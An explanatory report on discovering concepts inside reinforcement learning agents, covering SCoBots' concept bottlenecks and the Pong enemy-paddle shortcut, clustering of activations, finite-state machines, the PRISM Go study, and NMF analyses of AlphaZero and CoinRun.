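# Discovering concepts from agent internals instead of specifying them in advance

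## Why a list of concepts chosen in advance limits what can be found

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in a game or a physical setting and collects a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise that score. Agents trained this way play video games at or above human level and control robots, but their decisions come from neural networks whose numbers nobody can interpret directly. Researchers usually explain these decisions in terms of concepts, which are properties of a situation that a person can state and check, such as "the ball is above the paddle". They can list the concepts before they look at the agent, or they can extract candidates from its internal activity and then work out what those candidates mean, which is called concept discovery. The case for discovery rests on a weakness of the written list, which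 the video game Pong illustrates.

### Policies, activations and probes

In Atari Pong, two paddles at opposite edges of the screen hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves the right paddle, and the game's program moves the left one, which researchers call the enemy. A miss gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins. The agent's final score is its points minus the enemy's, so it lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). An agent that presses buttons at random loses almost every point and scores about −20.7.

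An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, built a Pong policy small enough to draw neuron by neuron for an interactive exhibit. Its input is the difference between two frames of the game, an 80 by 96 grid of pixels with values of −1, 0 or 1. A single hidden layer of 200 neurons turns this grid into 200 numbers, called the layer's activation, and an output layer turns those numbers into probabilities for "up" and "down". Anything about the ball that affects the agent's move has to pass through those 200 unlabeled numbers.

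The simplest tool for finding a concept in a layer's activations is a linear probe. A researcher picks a concept, such as the height of the ball, and records the activation h and the true height for thousands of frames. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the true height. (For a yes-or-no concept, the researcher fits a classifier of the same form.) If the formula also works on new frames, the layer encodes the ball's height in a form that a weighted sum can read out. This doesn't show that the policy uses it. And because the researcher has to choose and label the concept before fitting the probe, probes can only test for concepts the researcher has already thought of.

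In a concept bottleneck, the agent's action depends on its input only through a set of concepts. The designer splits the network into two functions. The first turns the input x into a vector c of k concept values, and the second computes the action from c alone. A person who reads c and the second function has therefore seen everything behind the action. The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts in which an explanation may be given. In a bottleneck, it consists of the k concepts in c, which the designer usually chooses.

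### The SCoBots study

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) applied this design to Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calling their agents SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with a class such as "ball" or "enemy", a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation. A relation extractor then applies functions to those objects, including horizontal and vertical distance, speed, velocity and a projected landing point. Finally, an action selector uses the resulting numbers to choose which button to press. The designers fixed both the properties and the functions beforehand. For these experiments they also used OCAtari, a tool that supplies the objects in Atari games, so the agent did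 not have to learn to detect them.

The action selector begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, trained on 20 million frames. The researchers then distil it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about concept values that ends in an action. They chose the vocabulary in advance because, they argue, methods that learn concepts without supervision don't guarantee that people will understand the resulting concepts. The restriction did little harm to performance in Pong, where SCoBots with the full vocabulary averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for similar agents that read raw pixels and 14.6 for a human reference player.

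In the Pong state the researchers examined, the tree's action depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's paddle, which suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball. But an agent that lines up with the enemy's paddle also lines up with the ball, because the game moves that paddle up and down after the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They add that the ball sometimes flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

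A rule of this kind is a shortcut that earns reward in training but departs from the intended task when conditions change. To see whether the agents depended on it, the researchers tested them under changed conditions, including a version of Pong in which the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. SCoBots and pixel-reading agents had all won the ordinary game comfortably, but in this version their scores dropped to around −20.7, the level of random play.

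Importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem in the pixel-reading agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as one would expect of sound play. An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), had used similar maps on a strong Pong agent and concluded that it attended to little besides its own paddle while the ball approached. Neither set of maps singled out the enemy paddle as a stand-in for the ball. Such maps can show where a network is sensitive but not why.

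In another version, the enemy is "lazy" and stays still from when it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The agent then can't use the enemy's height as a guide when it needs one. Delfosse and colleagues included this version in their test environments, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later published scores on it for a wider range of players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). In the table, DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA are standard training algorithms, applied here to raw pixels. The agent with object masks sees frames with the background removed.

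| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| People after 10 to 15 minutes of practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

DQN and PPO score more than 30 points lower in a version of Pong that novices find no harder than the original. The score of IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network, barely drops, and the agent with object masks keeps most of its score. Whether an agent learns the shortcut in Pong therefore depends a good deal on the training set-up.

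A network might fail on a screen with a missing or motionless paddle simply because it never encountered such a screen in training. For the pixel-reading agents, the score alone cannot rule that out. The SCoBots evidence is better because the enemy's paddle appears in the tree, the correlation explains why following it works, and hiding it ruins the agent's play.

Every concept in a SCoBot has a name, so a person can delete one and retrain the agent, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. After they removed the enemy from the list of objects, the new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play the version with the invisible enemy, so the game does not require watching the enemy. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the enemy.

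Pruning a concept vocabulary works when the designer correctly judges which concepts matter. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built SCoBots that learn to detect objects for themselves and produce a set of if-then rules. In Pong, with the larger of two network sizes, the rules scored 14.4 with a pruned vocabulary and −7.6 with the full one. In Boxing, the full vocabulary did better, scoring 51.8 against 37.8 for the pruned one. The original SCoBots also did better in Boxing with the full vocabulary, scoring 97.1 against 69.0. The designers had removed the concepts they considered unimportant for Boxing, but some of them were apparently useful.

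### The same tree without the enemy in its vocabulary

SCoBots exposed the shortcut because "enemy" was one of the object classes and "vertical distance" was one of the functions. If the designers had left out the enemy, reasonably assuming that the point of Pong is to hit the ball, the tree could not have shown any reliance on the enemy.

The pruned agent shows what happens when a concept bottleneck leaves out the enemy. Its action cannot depend on the enemy, so it learns to follow the ball, and its tree contains rules about the ball. It scores 17.5 and the unpruned agent scores 17.2, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Neither the tree nor the score would have revealed that ordinary Pong agents follow the enemy, and the designers would have had no reason to test for this by hiding the enemy.

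The outcome is worse when the vocabulary is used to explain an existing network. Suppose a pixel-reading policy follows the enemy's paddle, and a researcher fits a tree to its actions using only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle are 99.6% correlated, so the tree can reproduce nearly all of the policy's moves with rules like "if the ball is above the paddle, go up". The researcher would see a short, sensible explanation that matches the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but is wrong about its cause. A linear probe would not catch the error. Even if a layer carried the enemy's height and nothing about the ball, a probe could still account for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height, because the squared correlation is 0.992.

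Three years before Delfosse and colleagues described the Pong problem as previously unknown, Neuwirth and Riley had come across much the same thing without a list of concepts. They trained agents against a programmed opponent that always followed the ball, as Atari's does, and the agents often won with 21 points. But the agents did no better than chance against people, or against an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents had been reading the ball's position off the opponent's paddle. They had changed opponents because their exhibit needed an agent that visitors could play against, and they discovered the problem as a by-product. Their suspicion was well founded, but the SCoBots tree could show which specific quantity was used in which decision. This is an advantage of named concepts, provided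 the right one is on the list.

### The circularity

Let π be the policy and let c₁, …, cₖ be the concepts in the vocabulary. An explanation in that vocabulary is a function g(c₁, …, cₖ) that matches the output of π on a set of recorded situations. Suppose π also depends on a property u that is not in the vocabulary. If the listed concepts predict u well on the recorded situations, g uses them in place of u and still matches π very closely, as in the case of Pong without the enemy. If they predict u badly, the match is poor, and the researcher learns that something is missing but not what it is. The explanation omits u in both cases, because it can only confirm or reject concepts the designer thought of. The rest of this report calls this limitation circularity.

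A fixed vocabulary can lead to concepts nobody anticipated, but only ones built from what is already in it. The SCoBots team listed some objects and functions, and the software applied the functions to pairs of objects. One of the combinations turned out to matter, although nobody on the team had proposed that agents might steer by the enemy's paddle.

The scoreboard is a good example of a concept that designers leave out. Delfosse and colleagues mention the score display as an object that a user could remove from Pong, and Grandien and colleagues filtered it out of their object detector as irrelevant to play. Yet *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a strong Pong agent that constantly checks both the scoreboard and the enemy's paddle, although it needs neither to win. If an agent played differently when it was ahead, an explanation built from concepts that don't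 include the score could not express that.

Making the list longer helps up to a point, and SCoBots users can add new functions at any time. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that irrelevant concepts make training harder and the tree harder to read, and the −7.6 that Grandien and colleagues got from the full Pong vocabulary suggests how large the harm can be. A longer list also doesn't help with properties that nobody has considered. Designers still make these choices by hand in recent work on agents that receive objects instead of pixels. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, raised the typical score of one such agent over 13 Atari games from 0.54 to 1.10 of human level by giving positions relative to a chosen object instead of the corner of the screen. The designers pick that object (in Pong, the agent's paddle), and the list of object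 types is fixed before training starts.

### Where the designer's choices come back in

Discovery methods start from the activations instead of a list of concepts. Researchers may group activations into clusters, or use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The resulting clusters or dictionary entries are discovered units, which researchers name only after finding them. The designer's expectations can still influence the results at four points, and later sections assess each method at those points.

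1. The data. Someone decides which situations to record activations from. In games against the standard enemy, the heights of ball and enemy move together almost perfectly, so a method that looks only for patterns in those recordings has very little with which to tell them apart. Recordings with a lazy enemy would separate the two, but a researcher has to think of making them.

2. The form a unit may take. A clustering method assigns each moment of play to one group, while a sparse dictionary describes it as a sum of several parts. If the policy computes something that does not fit the permitted form, the method will break it up, blur it or miss it. SCoBots had the same limit in plain sight, since a relation between objects could enter the tree only if one of the designers' functions expressed it.

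3. The naming. A discovered unit arrives as a set of numbers, and a person or a language model then attaches a concept to it. Imagine a unit that rises and falls with the enemy's paddle. It will also rise and fall with the ball, and someone who expects a Pong agent to watch the ball will probably call it "ball height". The circularity is then back, at a later stage and harder to notice.

4. The test. To check that a unit matters, researchers can intervene, which means changing the unit while the agent runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes, or they can alter the game. Both require a guess about what to change. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Atari test games, comes with ten ready-made changes to Pong, including a lazy enemy, an enemy that moves at random and a score held at zero. With these, a check for dependence on the enemy or the scoreboard takes very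 little work. They are also a list that somebody wrote in advance, and a shortcut that none of the ten changes disturbs would pass them all.

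## Grouping an agent's internal states into clusters

Clustering is the simplest discovery method. An algorithm sorts thousands of recorded moments of play into groups with similar activations, and a person then tries to work out what the members of each group share. It is harder to show that the agent itself uses those groups. One of the most detailed recent attempts includes control experiments that provide evidence against its conclusion.

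### The k-means procedure

The researcher lets the trained agent play and saves the activation of one layer at every moment, usually the last layer before the output. This gives a long list of vectors h₁, …, hₙ. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two activations and how many clusters, K, to look for. The most common algorithm, k-means, uses ordinary straight-line distance and looks for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise

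J = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖²

K-means groups activations into K clusters by reducing J, the sum of the squared distances from each activation to its nearest centre. The algorithm starts from K centres, often picked at random from the data. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase J. The researcher then looks at the game frames that correspond to the activations in each cluster.

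Suppose that a Pong agent has a layer with only two neurons, and that a researcher records four frames:

| Frame | Ball | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | low, moving away | (0, 0) |
| B | low, approaching | (0, 2) |
| C | high, moving away | (3, 0) |
| D | high, approaching | (3, 2) |

With K = 2 and starting centres at A and C, frame B joins A (the squared distance is 4, against 13 to C) and D joins C. The centres move to (0, 1) and (3, 1), every frame is at distance 1 from its centre, and J is 4. The clusters are "ball low" and "ball high". If the starting centres are A and B instead, C joins A and D joins B. The centres move to (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 2), and J is 9. No frame is closer to the other centre, so the algorithm stops with the clusters "moving away" and "approaching". Researchers usually try several starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

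The grouping with the lowest J isn't necessarily the one that matters to the agent. If the second neuron's outputs were doubled, J would be 16 for the high and low clusters and 9 for the other pair, so the other pair would now have the lower J. Yet the agent's policy would stay the same if the next layer halved the weight it gives to that neuron.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, group situations by how much the policy relies on each input feature instead of by activations. They warn against including the agent's actions in the distance measure, because explaining an action by its cluster would then be circular.

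### Maps of Atari agents

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 game states from Atari agents trained with the DQN algorithm, along with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each state. They used the t-SNE algorithm to plot the states on a two-dimensional map, where states with similar activations lie close together. They then coloured the map by game features and looked at the frames in each region.

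In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel up one side so that the ball gets trapped above the wall. Three neighbouring clusters on the map contained states in which the agent was digging this tunnel. Once the agent entered these clusters, it did not leave until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. A designer would be unlikely to include this bug in a list of concepts written in advance, so finding it is a success for discovery.

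The activations determined where the points lay on the map, but the researchers relied more on prior ideas to interpret it. They coloured the points using features they had written by hand for each game, such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks and whether one column of bricks was clear. They reported that these features brought out patterns they could not see otherwise, and the features also guided much of the naming.

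Zahavy and colleagues also automated the grouping. They ran a version of k-means on each state's two map coordinates and the agent's estimate of its future reward. The algorithm considered neighbouring moments when assigning each state to a cluster, so that assignments would not switch rapidly from frame to frame. They tried 15 to 25 clusters, because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters did better on their criteria, which included how well the model reproduced the agent's value estimates. This is good evidence of structure in the recordings, but it doesn't show that the network chooses its actions by distinguishing between these clusters.

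### Finite-state machines from agents with memory

Some policies have a memory, a vector that the network updates at every step. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) turned such policies into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, each tied to an action, and rules for which state comes next after each kind of screen. The researchers trained a small network to convert each memory vector into a code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the vector from the code. Vectors with the same code form a cluster. A second network encoded the features that the policy extracts from the screen in the same way.

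They then inserted both networks into the policy, retrained it where necessary to match the original policy's action probabilities, and recorded which codes followed which. A standard algorithm merged redundant states. On three artificial tasks with a known correct machine, the method recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings.

For Pong, the method produced a machine with 3 states and 10 kinds of screen that still won 21–0. Each kind of screen led to the same action whatever the current state, so the agent did not seem to need its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had just one kind of screen, so those agents ignored what they saw. The Freeway agent always pressed "up". In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423. The player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine failed to press it because the code reproduced that rare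 moment too poorly.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the small machines were hard to interpret. The merging step only preserves which actions follow which screens, and it had put Pong frames with nothing obvious in common into one state. They went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long run of states without branches with one arrow. For Pong, this left a single branching point, which the agent reached once per round.

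The frames on the different branches of that choice were almost identical, although an importance map for it highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sensible play. The ball starts from a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the branches matched this difference. When Danesh and colleagues forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it still scored 21. They pruned the machines for seven Atari games in this way, and all seven could then play without using the screen and without losing points.

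The two Pong results, one machine that needs no memory and another that needs no screen, are compatible because these versions of the games run identically every time. The step number and the screen therefore carry the same information, much as the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle did.

The results were different with more randomness. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, pruning left two branching points with a clear meaning, based mainly on how fast the pole was falling. In a simulated moon lander, at least 184 branching points remained. Atari games with added randomness produced machines with many states that appeared in only one episode.

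Separate states may also be the wrong way to represent some memories. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat the same maze or game level many times without clearing their memory. The memory vector settled into a closed loop and returned to it after a disturbance. A finite-state machine would divide such a loop into separate states, and the boundaries between them might not mean anything.

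### Training the clusters together with the policy

An Atari game looks much the same each time it is played, so a cluster of Atari states may reflect little more than visual similarity. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024) instead used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels with different layouts and backgrounds. They also objected that a t-SNE map changes drastically when the random seed changes or the number of states is halved.

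Their solution is a module that learns clusters while the agent learns to play. One part maps each state's features to a point in two dimensions. Another part keeps eight centres and gives each point the number of its nearest centre, which is called vector quantisation. That number then goes back into the policy as an extra input. The training loss is

L = L_RL + c · (500 · L_map + L_code)

L_RL is the usual PPO training loss. L_map is small when states with similar features are close together on the two-dimensional map. L_code is the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Minimising it moves the centres towards the points without moving the points, much like the second step of k-means. The factor c rises with the agent's score to a maximum of 1, because there is little structure to find early in training.

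The agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents, and many clusters were easy to describe. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contained high jumps with the ledge below still in view, and another the final approach to the mushroom. In all three games measured, pixel differences within a cluster were larger after training than before, so the clusters were not just collections of similar pictures. The agents also switched clusters less often after training in FruitBot and Jumper, though hardly less in Ninja.

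Zhang and colleagues paid 15 people to watch clips sorted by cluster, with ten people rating each game. They rated how strongly they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed one consistent skill, matched its description and helped explain the agent. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 on a five-point scale. The researchers had written the descriptions, and nobody rated randomly sorted clips for comparison. The scores show that people accept the descriptions when they see them, but not that they would have arrived at them independently.

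The obvious interpretation of some clusters turned out to be wrong. The "approach the mushroom" cluster in Ninja depended on the wall at the right edge of the level. In one episode the agent entered this cluster with no mushroom in sight and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. In Jumper, where a radar points towards a hidden carrot, the researchers erased the carrot from a frame in a "touching the carrot" cluster. The frame stayed in that cluster, which suggests that membership depends on the radar. This test used a single frame and did not check what the agent would have done.

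Zhang and colleagues ask whether game-playing agents naturally organise what they know into clusters, but their design makes that hard to answer because L_map also changes the features. They note that training with both terms packs each cluster more tightly. In their t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent for the game CoinRun, the points spread out without clear clusters. The clear clusters came from agents trained with the module, so they are poor evidence about agents trained without it.

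### PRISM, where the policy sees only the cluster

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) trains a policy to play Go on a 7×7 board against GnuGo, a standard open-source program, with a cluster number as its only input. A PPO agent first learns to play, and its encoder, the part of the network that turns the board into 128 numbers, then stays fixed. K-means sorts the encoder's activations into 64 clusters, numbered C0 to C63. Finally, a new policy learns to choose moves from the cluster number. It wins 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

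To test whether the clusters drive play, Pravetz took 500 board positions and replaced the cluster of each with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. This is limited evidence, because the new policy's choice depends only on the cluster number and which moves are legal. The 69.4% therefore mostly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

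In a second, more informative experiment, Pravetz replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever the game was in a given cluster, for 500 games per cluster. Without interference, the agent won every game. The most frequent cluster, C47, covers 33.0% of positions, and random moves there lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points. C16 covers only 15.4% of positions, but random moves there lowered the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For two other clusters the drops were 9.4 and 7.2 points, and for the remaining 60 they were less than 5 points each. Pravetz describes 51.8% as close to random play, although a random player wins just 3.5% of its games. The comparison with C47 shows that the number of random moves can't explain the larger drop for C16. The choice of move matters more in C16 positions, but Pravetz doesn't identify what those positions have in common.

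These tests all evaluate the new policy. The original agent chose its moves from all 128 numbers, and it may have relied on differences between positions that k-means put in the same cluster. The new policy cannot use those differences. Its high win rate shows that an agent can beat GnuGo using these clusters, but not that the original agent did so. The finite-state machines have a milder version of this problem, because a machine that scores 423 in Breakout cannot fully describe an agent that scores 773.

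### Do the same clusters come back?

The starting centres of k-means are random, so Pravetz repeated the clustering with three seeds and compared the results using two measures. The first, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), looks at every pair of positions and counts the pairs that both clusterings put together. If S is that count, E the count expected by chance and M the average number of pairs that each clustering puts together, then

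ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

Identical clusterings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0. In the four-frame example, the high/low clustering puts A with B and C with D, while the other puts A with C and B with D. The two clusterings share no pairs, so S is 0. Since E is 2 × 2 / 6 ≈ 0.67 and M is 2, the ARI is −0.5.

The second measure, normalised mutual information (NMI), shows how much knowing a position's cluster in one result helps predict its cluster in the other. It is the information the two clusterings share divided by the average information in each, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0, because knowing whether the ball is high doesn't help predict whether it is approaching.

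Across seeds, PRISM's clusters had an ARI of 0.214 and an NMI of 0.587. Pravetz attributes the gap to arbitrary cluster numbering and to positions near the borders between clusters, and concludes that the underlying groups are stable. The first reason is mistaken, because renumbering the clusters changes neither measure. NMI is not corrected for chance, so it tends to be inflated when there are many clusters. Border positions may explain part of the disagreement, but an ARI of 0.214 still means that different seeds group the positions quite differently. The C16 result comes from one fixed seed, and another seed may not produce a cluster with the same members.

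### A fixed move that wins 97% of games

Pravetz's main aim was to transfer a policy from one agent to another. The PPO agent and a weaker DQN agent each have their own 64 clusters. Pravetz matched the two sets by the similarity of their centres and let the policy trained on the PPO agent's clusters play from the DQN agent's clusters. If clusters carry strategy, a good match should produce good play and a bad match should ruin it. The paper compares several ways of matching:

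| How the clusters are matched | Games won |
|---|---|
| All 64 to a single cluster | 97.2% |
| Best overall one-to-one match | 68.8% |
| The same after rotating one set of centres | 51.6% |
| Random one-to-one match | 48.4% |
| By cluster number | 9.2% |
| No policy, random moves | 3.5% |

The match that discards all information about the board wins by far the most games. It maps every cluster to the same one, which makes the policy prefer the same move in every position. Since a stone can't go on an occupied point, the policy presumably works down a fixed ranking of moves. Pravetz acknowledges this result and says it is not a transfer of strategy. Random matches won between 0% and 96% of games depending on the seed, and their average was not significantly different from that of the best match.

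The same problem arose with a third agent, which had learned by imitating GnuGo. Its encoder put every position that came up in play into one cluster, and the policy trained on that cluster still won 98% of its games. A player can therefore beat this opponent on this board without looking at the position, so win rates cannot show that the clusters contain information about strategy.

This also weakens the C16 result. An agent playing a fixed winning sequence would also lose games if random moves interrupted it at the wrong time. Repeating the experiments against an opponent that fixed play can't beat would make them much more informative.

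Pravetz also tried the method on Breakout, where the PPO agent's reward fell from 15.1 to 0.3 per life, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that k-means groups frames with similar activations, even if the ball is moving in different directions and the paddle has to go opposite ways. The original agent played well from the same activations, so they must have contained the information that the clusters lost. Koul and colleagues' Breakout machine did much better with discrete states, but Danesh and colleagues showed that such a machine can play the unvarying version of the game without tracking the ball. Zahavy and colleagues' clusters described stages of the game, such as digging the tunnel. Clusters seem better suited to describing such stages than to representing a quantity like the ball's position, which changes continuously and determines each move.

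### Clustering behaviour instead of activations

Several methods with similar names and mathematics don't use the policy's internals. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to turn recorded sequences of states and actions into discrete codes, then group the codes into behaviours. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the groups included "filling oxygen", "moving left" and three that they could describe only as kinds of exploration. In a small grid world, they had trouble interpreting one of the clusters.

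Rishav and colleagues train one model to imitate each behaviour, then explain an action by picking the behaviour whose model best predicts it. This connects the action to similar moments in the recordings, so two agents that behaved the same way would get the same explanation even if their internal computations were entirely different. The researchers also adjusted one setting until the clusters were easy for people to interpret, which let their expectations influence the clusters before they named them.

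Such clusters can still be useful. *InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) divides demonstrations of robot-arm tasks into segments and uses the end of each segment as a subgoal when training a new policy. In set-ups seen during training, the new policy stacked one cube on another in 63.0% of attempts, compared with 58.8% for a policy trained with human-defined subgoals. Across the methods the paper compared, success was only weakly related to how closely the discovered subgoals matched the human ones. Concepts can help a robot even if its designers would not have chosen them, though these came from the demonstrations and not from a policy's activations.

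Clusters of an agent's body states are easy to mistake for clusters of its internal states. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) analysed a policy that makes a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. It clustered 5,000 recorded body states (posture, joint angles and speeds) and chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster most predictable from the current one. This gave ten phases that followed each other in a roughly regular cycle. The paper concludes that the policy has acquired this structure internally, but the clustering used no activations. Any steady running gait repeats the same postures in the same order, so a simple hand-written controller would produce phases too.

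## Splitting activations into parts and sparse dictionaries

Clustering gives each moment of play only one label. In the four-frame Pong example, the ball was either high or low and either approaching or moving away, and k-means with two clusters could pick up only one of those differences. Four clusters would tell all the frames apart, but no single cluster would stand for "approaching", and a person would have to notice that two of them share that property. With ten independent yes-or-no facts, clustering would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters to separate every combination, whereas a method that lets several units be active at once would need only ten units.

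Methods of this kind describe an activation h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + f_m u_m

Each direction u is a vector with as many entries as h, and the method learns it from the recordings. The amounts f change from frame to frame. The directions are the discovered units. To name the first one, a researcher works out what the frames with a large f₁ have in common. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both work this way but differ in how many directions they usually allow and in how they restrict the sum.

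### Non-negative matrix factorisation

The researcher stacks n recorded activations into a table H, with one row per recording and one column per neuron. Many layers end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so H has no negative entries. NMF approximates H as the product of two smaller tables and looks for the pair that minimises

‖H − AU‖², with every entry of A and U at least 0

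U contains r directions, usually called factors, and each row of A gives the amount of every factor in one recording. Because no entry in U or A can be negative, factors can't cancel each other out.

In the Pong example, the activations were (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). Two factors, (1, 0) for "ball high" and (0, 1) for "ball approaching", rebuild all four frames exactly. If negative numbers were allowed, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would work just as well, though neither matches a simple fact about the ball. For instance, (0, 2) is the first minus the second. Allowing only non-negative numbers rules this pair out and leaves the readable pair as the only exact solution, apart from scale and order. Real recordings are rarely this tidy, and the result can depend on r and on the random starting values.

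*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applies NMF to DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The researchers first trained probes for a long list of chess concepts, then used NMF to look for concepts the list might have missed. AlphaZero's network has 20 successive blocks, each of which outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board. For each block, the researchers made a table with one row for every square in 10,000 positions, or 640,000 rows, and used NMF to reduce its 256 columns to 36 factors. They could then shade a chessboard by the amount of one factor on each square and look for a pattern.

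Some patterns were clear. One factor showed the squares a player could reach by moving diagonally. In the first block it covered moves of at most three squares, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares and longer moves take several blocks to compute. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a square. Another seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

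NMF found these factors without a list of concepts, but the ones people could name were all concepts a chess player could have listed in advance. Most factors in the later blocks, which are closer to the choice of move, remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the numbers stored at a square may no longer describe that square, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks.

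### Objects in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used NMF on an agent that plays CoinRun, then edited the network to test what they found. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws through randomly generated levels to reach a coin at the end of each one.

A factor can be prominent in a layer's activations without affecting what the agent does. The researchers therefore also factorised attributions, which measure how much each number in the layer contributes to an output. The output here was V, the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin. For an activation h, the attribution is

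h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇V(αh) dα

∇V measures how sensitive the estimate is to each entry of the activation. The integral averages that sensitivity as the activation grows from zero to its actual value, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The resulting attributions add up to V(h) − V(0), so they divide the estimate among the neurons. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before applying NMF.

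In the third of the network's five image-processing layers, the factors matched coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other objects. Some factors did not correspond neatly to a single object. The researchers could label one only as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and the coin factor also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which the game displays when the agent is running to the right at full speed.

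To test the buzzsaw factor, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored that direction. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses from other causes did not increase. The same edit for left-moving enemies raised the losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. These results are much better evidence of what the factors do than a set of matching pictures. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edited agent lost far fewer, so its network must also detect buzzsaws in some way that the factor does not capture.

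The factors' interpretability depended on the variety of the training levels. The researchers varied the number of levels and trained two agents at each number. Two of the researchers independently rated how interpretable each agent's factors were, and the last column averages the four ratings for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Factors rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
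| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

To explain this, Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis", which says that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, when training varies enough at that level, and rarely does so otherwise. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game, and the layer that detects objects was the only one they could read well. An agent trained on only 100 game levels can memorise them, so it has little need to recognise objects in general. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, Atari games like Pong, which barely change from one round to the next, are among the worst places to look for readable features.

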